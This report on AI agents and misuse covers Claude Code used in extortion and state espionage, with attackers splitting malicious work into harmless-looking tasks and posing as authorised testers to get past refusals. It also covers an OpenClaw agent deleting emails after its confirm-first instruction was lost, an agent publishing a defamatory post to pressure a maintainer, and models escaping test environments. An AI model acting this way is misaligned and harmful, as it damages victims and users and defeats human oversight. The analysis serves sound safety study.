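Outside the chat window, X let Grok do nothing but post replies. An AI agent can also read files, run programs, send messages and delete things, often with the same permissions as the person who started it. Criminals and spies have used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Other people have connected models to their own accounts through a free program called OpenClaw, with some unpleasant results. These cases are a harder test of the claim about distribution than Grok was, because Anthropic had tested its models as agents before release.

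### How a chat model becomes an agent

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer writes software around it, often called scaffolding, which works roughly like this:

1. The software sends the model a goal, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as "search the inbox" or "run this command".
2. The model replies with an answer or with a request to use one of the tools.
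3. The software checks whether the agent has permission, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The software sends everything back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or somebody stops it.

Scaffolding can also save notes between sessions and run several copies of the model at once. Some people leave their agents working overnight.

In a chat window, a person decides whether to act on what the model writes. As the model gets more tools and permissions, it can do more without waiting for that decision, so the same mistake by the same model can have very different results.

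| Setting | What happens if the model wrongly picks 500 emails as junk |
|---|---|
| Chat window with a pasted list of emails | The user gets bad advice |
| Agent that can read the inbox | The user gets bad advice, and text hidden in an email can now influence the model |
| Agent that can delete emails but must ask | The user can refuse, if they check the list |
| Agent that can delete emails unattended | The emails disappear before anyone looks |

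Agents can cause harm even when nobody has bad intentions. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in which a Claude Code agent reportedly deleted the infrastructure, database and backups of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community. Agents also save labour for people who do have bad intentions, who no longer have to type every command.

### Two campaigns with Claude Code

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. Programmers describe what they want in ordinary language, and the agent edits files and runs commands on their computer.

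Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code looked for weak points, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, but were occasionally higher.

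The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code reads as it works, including a false claim to be an authorised security tester. Anthropic judged that one person had achieved the impact of a criminal team. That may be right, but nobody knows how much this person could have done without the agent.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

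The attackers wrote scaffolding that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. They relied mostly on free, well-known security tools and built their own software to connect those tools to the model.

From the speed, volume and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The AI's share depends on what one counts. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If the person worked two minutes when the agent worked one hour, and ten minutes when it worked four, the person supplied only 3% or 4% of the working time.

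Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the system card had concluded

Anthropic doesn't name the models in its accounts of the two campaigns. The newest ones available were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. By the time of the espionage campaign, Opus 4.1, released in August, was also available.

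In the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic had described something close to the extortion case. One of its threat models was a large increase in small attacks by unskilled criminals, and it identified the difficulty of automating or speeding up such attacks as the main barrier. The testers also gave the model realistic tools. It had a command line and standard security tools on a version of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing that the extortionist later used to run Claude Code.

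Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 challenges about breaking into websites and two of four that involved several machines on a network. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. No Claude model had previously solved a network challenge without help. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain".

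The extortion case is consistent with this. Anthropic estimated the direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If each of the 17 victims had suffered $10 million of damage, the total would have been $170 million, a serious crime but a small addition to those losses. But Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so an increase in ordinary crime couldn't automatically trigger extra safeguards.

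The espionage campaign is harder to reconcile with the tests. Anthropic had reserved its higher risk level for models that could greatly help sophisticated state attackers or massively scale up their operations. In August it reported that Opus 4.1 was below that level in every area it had evaluated. Three months later it wrote that the attackers had, with little human involvement, reached a scale typical of state campaigns. People could disagree about whether a handful of successful intrusions counts as "massively" scaling up, but the campaign was at least closer to the higher level than the test results suggested.

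Anthropic had also tested whether the models would carry out malicious programming requests, using 150 clearly prohibited requests and 100 borderline or harmless ones. Opus 4 scored 88% for safety without additional safeguards, and close to 100% with them. The espionage group got around this sort of protection by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless, so a model that refuses nearly every openly malicious request can still carry out most of a malicious plan.

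Anthropic later dated its discovery of the extortion case to June 2025, before it released Opus 4.1. For that release it ran only automated tests of dangerous capabilities, including a subset of its cyber tests, and commissioned no new assessment from government testers (Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*). It limited the testing because the new model was only slightly better than Opus 4. On one set of 35 challenges, Opus 4.1 solved 18 and Opus 4 solved 16. Comparing two models saves effort, but it can't reveal that criminals have found a new use for an ability both models have.

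### Doubts about the espionage report

Many security specialists distrusted the November report because they couldn't check it. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic hadn't published any indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an attack. Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get the models to do things that nobody else could.

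Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told an alarmed US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack reported. LeCun thought Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its rivals.

Beaumont's complaint was fair. Only Anthropic can see the conversations, and it gains if people believe its models are powerful, although admitting that spies used them is awkward publicity. Anthropic has since found other groups working in a similar way, which weakens Tentler's doubt, but that evidence also comes from Anthropic. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argued in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that even people who think AI-enabled hacking is feeble now would be foolish to assume it will stay that way.

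### Intrusions in 2026

Anthropic's next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes technical traces for several cases. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse.

| Operators | Reported reach | Work they gave to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Running phishing campaigns, and rebuilding malware after security software detected it |
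| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | About 200 customers of one software provider, among others | Searching for exposed passwords and copying data |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 targets | Looking for unknown flaws in security products |
| One French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks, with about 140,000 records taken from one platform | Studying targets and reviewing code |

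Microsoft provided some outside support for the Russian case in July 2026, when it described the same method of reaching victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Its description is evidence about the intrusions, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work AI did.

The cases only partly support Anthropic's argument, echoed in CyberScoop's summary, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. There is stronger evidence that agents let capable people attack more targets at once. The Russian group appears to be an established state operation, ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and one of the Chinese students had interned at a security company. The lone activist is a better example of Anthropic's argument, but nobody can know what that person would have managed without AI.

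Several of the attackers also used stolen API keys. An API key works like a password that lets software use a model through the owner's account. The activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. The owners were charged for the attackers' use, and the requests appeared to come from legitimate customers.

Stolen keys weaken one of the main advantages of hosting a model instead of letting people download it. Anthropic can cancel a stolen key when it notices the misuse, but banning the attacker's own account achieves little. No test of the model before release could show how many customers would leave their keys exposed.

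### OpenClaw

Anthropic controls both the model and the scaffolding in Claude Code, while OpenClaw separates the two. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It was briefly called Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and works with models from various developers. People give it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and can connect it to their email, calendar, files and other accounts. It can run at set times and continue a task unprompted. Users can extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that other people share online.

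Developers could already build such assistants, because models had been able to use tools through APIs for years, but OpenClaw made it much easier. By early February, GitHub users had given the project more than 100,000 stars, though stars are a kind of bookmark and don't show how many people ran it. Moltbook, a social network for agents, brought still more attention, although 404 Media found that a huge amount of the activity there was clearly human.

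Security problems followed within weeks. Atherton lists malicious skills that reportedly stole users' passwords, and a leak from Moltbook that reportedly exposed private messages and API keys. The programmer Simon Willison had already described the danger in 2025 of an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta", and an assistant that manages someone's email has all three parts of it.

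### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, so she knew far more about AI failures than most OpenClaw users. She first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she let it work on her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails without confirming. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

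Yue thought the size of her real inbox had caused the problem. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task reaches that limit, the software replaces earlier text with a summary (context compaction). The summary apparently left out her instruction to ask first. She had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings, but wasn't sure she had found them all (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

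Her trial was a small pre-deployment assessment. It used the same software and kind of task, but the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A bigger one might have revealed the fault.

Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports hundreds of deleted emails, while a later roundup by Atherton lists the case as an attempt to delete them. Either way, the instruction to "confirm before acting" was a weak safeguard because it was just more text in the conversation. Losing it would have done much less harm if the software had required a click before each deletion, or if the agent had been given read-only access.

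### An agent's attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for a task labelled as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the submission, which was clearly AI-generated. The agent then replied with a link to a blog post in which it criticised him for "prejudice" (Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

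The agent, named MJ Rathbun, had searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Shambaugh considered the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. In a follow-up preserved by the AI Incident Database, he called it a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". Ars Technica then had to retract an article about the dispute because it attributed AI-invented quotations to him.

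The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several developers. He says he neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared (The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*).

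The anonymous operator has an obvious reason to blame the agent, so it's hard to be sure how independently it acted. He had also given it a written personality that included an instruction not to back down when it was right. Running the agent on an isolated machine was a sensible way to protect his own files, but it didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote.

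### Who assessed the whole system?

| Party | What it could assess | What it couldn't easily assess |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether the model follows instructions and refuses to harass people | Which accounts users connect, or what the scaffolding leaves out of a summary |
| OpenClaw's developers | Memory, permissions and requests for confirmation | Every model, skill and purpose that users might choose |
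| User | Their own settings, accounts and goals | How the model behaves in situations they haven't tried |

Developers do test some combinations. Anthropic tested Opus 4 in about 600 scenarios, some of which involved managing email, to see whether hidden text could divert an agent. Yue's problem arose without hidden text or an attacker. The operator of MJ Rathbun divided the work between several companies' models, so each company could see at most the part its own model handled.

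Fortune (2026) discussed Yue's experience in an article on "accountability laundering", the use of AI systems to obscure who is responsible for a decision. Knowledge was divided among the people involved, but that doesn't excuse them all equally. OpenClaw's developers were well placed to enforce confirmation in code. Yue could have limited what the agent was allowed to delete, though she did at least run a trial. The operator of MJ Rathbun could have insisted on reading anything about a named person before the agent published it, which would have taken him a few minutes.

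### Useful work by agents

Agents have helped defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign.

These agents can also write large programs with little supervision. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The AI use cost about $20,000. Anthropic had good reason to publicise this success, and the compiler produced less efficient code than established compilers do.

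Nobody can carefully read 100,000 lines of code as fast as agents write them, so Carlini relied on automated tests. The agents changed the code and reran the tests until they passed.

The Russian espionage group used much the same loop, except that it tested whether security software detected the malware. Anthropic could have prevented both uses by forbidding long unattended runs, but it would also have given up one of the most valuable things agents have turned out to do.

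### Better models or better access?

It is possible that agents became useful to criminals, and to everyone else, simply because the models improved. Suppose that a job has 20 steps and that a single mistake ruins it. If p is the chance of getting each step right, then

chance of finishing the job = p²⁰

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
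| 99% | 82% |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% is a modest improvement in a chat window, where a person checks every answer, but it makes success almost seven times as likely in an unattended loop. The exact figures don't matter much, since real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but they show why the same scaffolding could be useless with one model and valuable with the next.

Good evidence supports this view. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language in May 2025, the program passed only 9% of the advanced tests on average. Carlini's agents, using a newer model, produced their C compiler nine months later. The tasks were different, but it's hard to believe Opus 4 could have written the C compiler just as well.

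In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Claude Code was available throughout, so its launch can't explain the increase. Better models might explain it, but attackers' scaffolding also improved, and Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed.

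In the study, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but people who used only chat, only the API or only agentic tools posed about the same average risk. An interface can still increase total harm by attracting more attackers, even if the average attacker is no more dangerous. If 100 attackers use chat and 400 use an agent, and each does the same damage, the agent's users do four times as much harm in total. The study can't show whether Claude Code brought in additional attackers, because it includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity the company could describe in detail.

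The 2025 espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only about as many attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts did (30 from a standard catalogue). Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to the group's scaffolding. This is plausible, but the score already includes their judgement of how much the AI contributed, so it isn't independent evidence for that explanation.

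A fairer test would run an old model and a new one on the same tasks, each with and without the scaffolding. The results below are invented.

| Tasks finished out of 100 | Chat window | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 5 |
| New model | 4 | 60 |

Here the new model alone adds two tasks and the agent alone adds three, but together they add 58. Most of the gain comes from the combination, so it would be meaningless to credit a percentage of it to distribution. If real results look like this, the logarithmic method used to divide up the growth in deepfakes doesn't work for agents.

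Anthropic has run part of such an experiment. It gave Opus 4 scaffolding developed with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and had the model attack three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Opus 4 generally did better than the older Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Both models used the same scaffolding. Running them without it would show how much it had added.

Capability and access also reinforce each other, because users trust a capable agent with more access. Yue gave OpenClaw access to her real inbox because it had handled the test inbox well for weeks. She probably would not have given a worse agent that access.

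Stolen keys are the clearest exception, because they give attackers free access to the model without changing it. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the attackers it bans were using stolen keys.

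## Claude Mythos: a danger that capability testing found

Agents became more dangerous partly because their underlying models improved, and in early 2026 Anthropic found one such improvement in testing before release. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Because of the test results, Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. Criminals and spies had already used earlier Claude models for intrusions, but Anthropic restricted this one before it was misused.

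### From finding flaws to exploiting them

An attacker can do little with a software flaw without an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash or take over a machine. In March 2026, Anthropic still described Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos Preview to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser Firefox, and it succeeded 181 times. According to Anthropic's system card, this test consists of 250 attempts, so the success rate was about 72%. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

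| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Full takeovers in about 7,000 runs on open-source software | 0 | 10 |
| Known flaws exploited, out of 898, with two hours for each (ExploitGym) | 15 | 157 |
| Full control of the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, out of 41 flaws (ExploitBench) | 0 | 21 |

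The last two rows come from newer benchmarks built largely by university researchers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported on them in May. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

The large jump in capability appeared only when the testers asked for working exploits. On CyberGym, which mostly tests finding flaws, the new model looks like a decent improvement on the old one. On an older set of 35 hacking challenges, it succeeded in every attempt, so that test could no longer show how strong it was.

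Carlini and colleagues also tested the model on real software. They ran it through Claude Code in a container cut off from the internet, gave it a program's source code, and more or less asked it to find a security flaw. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

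The evidence is very strong that Claude Mythos can write exploits, but weaker that it can carry out a whole attack. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. Outside testers reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defences. The model failed on a simulated industrial system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model stronger than earlier ones but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably.

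### A restriction the policy did not require

Anthropic restricted the model because people at the company decided from the test results that a general release would help attackers too much. No capability threshold triggered the restriction. The system card concludes that catastrophic risks remained low, and a footnote explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Another developer with the same results and the same policy could have released the model without breaking any promise.

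Anthropic responded by choosing which organisations could use the model. It offered access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Automatic monitoring checked for misuse but did not block requests, because defenders, like attackers, may need exploits, in their case to test repairs.

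### Why the tests worked

Few people could write exploits this good, and each one often took them days or weeks. That scarcity had protected a lot of flawed software. A model that supplied the skill would remove the main obstacle for many attackers, so measuring the skill revealed a lot about the danger.

Testers could also measure this danger without any users. They needed only a container, a copy of the program and a secret file, and an exploit succeeded if it copied the file.

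Even a few users could have done serious damage, because millions of machines run the same browsers and operating systems, and one working exploit can affect many of them. In the formula from the first section, the number of people with access therefore hardly needs to grow. The factor that changed was the chance that an attempt works, which rose from at most 1% to 72% in the Firefox test. In the example of the free picture button, that chance stayed at 50%.

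Capability testing found the new skill without anyone having to foresee it. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to write exploits, and the ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. An assessment that considered only distribution would have missed the danger, because if Anthropic had released the model in the usual way, the customers and the interface would have been the same as for Opus 4.6.

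### Fable 5 and the June withdrawal

Anthropic aimed to eventually let the public use models this capable, with filters on dangerous uses. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It gave vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

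| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces places for about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and vetted partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody, after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
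| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access to newer models, including Mythos 5.1 |

The Commerce Department's order used export controls to bar foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Officials had first asked the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

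The dispute was about Fable's filters, because anyone who got past them completely would have Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to do this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described something much smaller, a method that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. It said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters without finding a method that worked broadly.

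The quick restoration fits Anthropic's account better but doesn't prove it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and said that government researchers had found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" (Free Press Journal). Even a filter that blocks exactly 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic therefore also relied on catching attackers, and kept customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate.

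In April the testers needed to know only what the model could do. By June they also had to know whether the filters would hold against members of the public, who could keep trying methods no tester had thought of. That was much harder to establish, even though the dangerous capability was well understood by then.

The order also hurt defenders. The EU lost access within days of Anthropic offering it in early June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). An official later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). To get the models back online, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Center for American Progress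 called the resulting arrangement de facto licensing.

### Thousands of repairs at once

Finding flaws became much easier than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

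Publishing a fix for a software flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview could write an exploit from the public description of a flaw and the change that fixed it. One such exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. This puts anyone who hasn't yet installed the update at risk, so Carlini and colleagues urged organisations to install security updates much faster.

But a hurried update can break the system it is meant to protect. Suppose an organisation installs 50 urgent updates a year and one in 500 causes an outage. It can expect one outage every ten years. If it has to install 500 a year and rushed testing doubles the failure rate, the organisation can expect two outages a year.

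Something like this may have begun. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), the Associated Press reported on a week of failures at several large organisations, including the US National Security Agency. The director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to patching flaws that AI had found, but this explanation covers only that outage. Officials and companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its own.

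As with the invented court cases, a misuse assessment would be unlikely to list this harm, since nobody involved wants to do damage. Carlini and colleagues saw part of the problem when they wrote that applying repairs without restarting machines or interrupting service might become more important. But they were advising defenders, and nobody had to consider that advice when deciding how many organisations should look for flaws at once.

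### Was the restriction excessive or self-serving?

Withholding a model is also good publicity. Some researchers suspected OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 for that reason, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in a model that large companies would want for their own security. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a further pause in November, which suggests that caution doesn't always cost a developer money.

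Still, the evidence makes the danger hard to dismiss as marketing. Software makers have fixed some of the flaws, the British government ran its own tests, and outside researchers checked the exploit results. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports on flaws it couldn't yet disclose, so people could later check that it had them. Professional reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they examined.

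A stronger objection is that attackers may not need the best model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that researchers had already used older models to produce sophisticated exploits within hours, and that weaker models in purpose-built systems have sometimes beaten stronger ones. If this were generally true, restricting one model would achieve little. But ExploitBench suggests that Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models. It gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws without specialised software, while the only other model to gain full control did so on two, using such software.

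The Trump administration called Anthropic reckless for releasing Fable 5, while many users complained that the model's filters blocked too much.

### A head start measured in months

Restricting access allowed time for repairs but did not give a permanent advantage. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within six to twelve months, between late November 2026 and May 2027. Open-weight models matter most here because no company can restrict who uses them.

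In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Counting from 7 April, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between early October and early November. It may take longer, because the estimate describes a general gap and Mythos Preview was an unusually big jump.

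The value of the delay depends on how fast people fix the flaws. If they fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 48% would be left after seven months (0.9⁷). Defenders without access to Mythos could use the time too, because Opus 4.6 and other public models were already good at finding flaws.

### The November pause

Similar concerns soon arose about other models. In August, OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and it introduced new safety practices (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The same month, Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

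On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In the same essay he announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The pause doesn't withdraw models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2.

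Anthropic had also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Over the summer, models from several companies had escaped from internal test environments, and some had hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. Restricting customers' access can't prevent such incidents, because they happen when the developer itself runs the model.

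## What AI incident records show and cannot show

Incident records cover hundreds of events a year, most of them far less well known than the cases discussed so far. In principle, they could show how often harm follows a change in distribution. But none of the three main records appears to have a field for how the user got access to the AI, and their totals depend heavily on what journalists and editors chose to look into.

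### Who collects the incidents, and how

Anyone can submit a news story or other report to the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in the event to include it, then give the event a number and file later reports under that number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, relies on this database because its records are reliable and stable. It also notes that the editors' work is slow and that the database favours English-language media and prominent events.

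The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories in many languages. It classes an event as an incident if harm has occurred and as a hazard if harm plausibly could. By September 2026 it held more than 17,000 incidents and hazards. One entry is a warning about AI from China's spy chief. In another, fraudsters promised a woman gains from an "AI-supported system" and stole her money. The monitor classes this as an AI incident in a machine-written explanation, although the fraudsters could easily have made up the system.

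The third record, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the database's reports and classifies each incident by cause, type of risk and severity. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that 1,600 incidents have been classified.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this method, in which two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. On severity, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched the experts' level of agreement, but on severity that level was low. On the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four models agreed with the experts' joint verdict less than chance would predict. MIT fixed this for its best model by rewriting the instructions, but tested them on the same ten incidents. It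 plans a larger study.

### Totals up to November 2026

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. It had never recorded 100 in a year before 2022. The OECD monitor, which has broader coverage, recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database's totals for past years can change as editors add older incidents.

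There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but the AI Incident Database numbers incidents in the order that editors add them. The first four rows below come from quarterly roundups by the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, and the last comes from the newest incident on its home page in mid-November.

| Period | Incident numbers | Added | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
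| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | About 210 | 60 |

The database is growing almost 80% faster than a year earlier. This increase reflects how many incidents the editors added as well as how many occurred.

It also counts every incident once, whatever its size. Two of the November additions are a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and a driverless bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. The millions of images that Grok made in January account for a handful of entries at most.

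### The 148 incidents added from May to July

Atherton sorted the May–July batch into ten groups. The last column gives the shares for the previous batch of 109, with some of his groups merged to match.

| Group | Incidents | Share | Share in February–April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% | 20% |
| Political and other influence operations | 25 | 17% | 15% |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and official documents | 19 | 13% | 9% |
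| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 | 12% | 6% |
| Sexual imagery | 12 | 8% | 10% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% | 11% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | 7% | 8% |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% | 11% |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 | 5% | 6% |
| Pricing, jobs, gambling and profiling | 5 | 3% | 3% |

Atherton warns that the clusters partly reflect what he researched and processed in those months, so they don't establish that physical accidents doubled in importance or that agents became less of a problem. For example, reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases.

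By my count from the titles on his list, 14 of the 25 influence operations concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Without them, influence operations' share of incidents would fall from 17% to 8% (11 of 134). Only 56 of the 148 incidents are dated between May and July. Another 53 are dated before 2026, and four have no date.

The apparent decline in agent incidents is just as doubtful. Atherton says that several notable ones from late July missed the cutoff for the batch. The Loss of Control Observatory counts reports of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping users' control. It recorded more than 300 in July, almost double its June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The observatory uses a different definition, so both records may be accurate, but someone who looked at only one would misjudge the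 trend.

The Kosovo search was still useful because it found events that the international press had mostly ignored. Similar searches in other small countries would probably find more.

### Attempts to classify misuse

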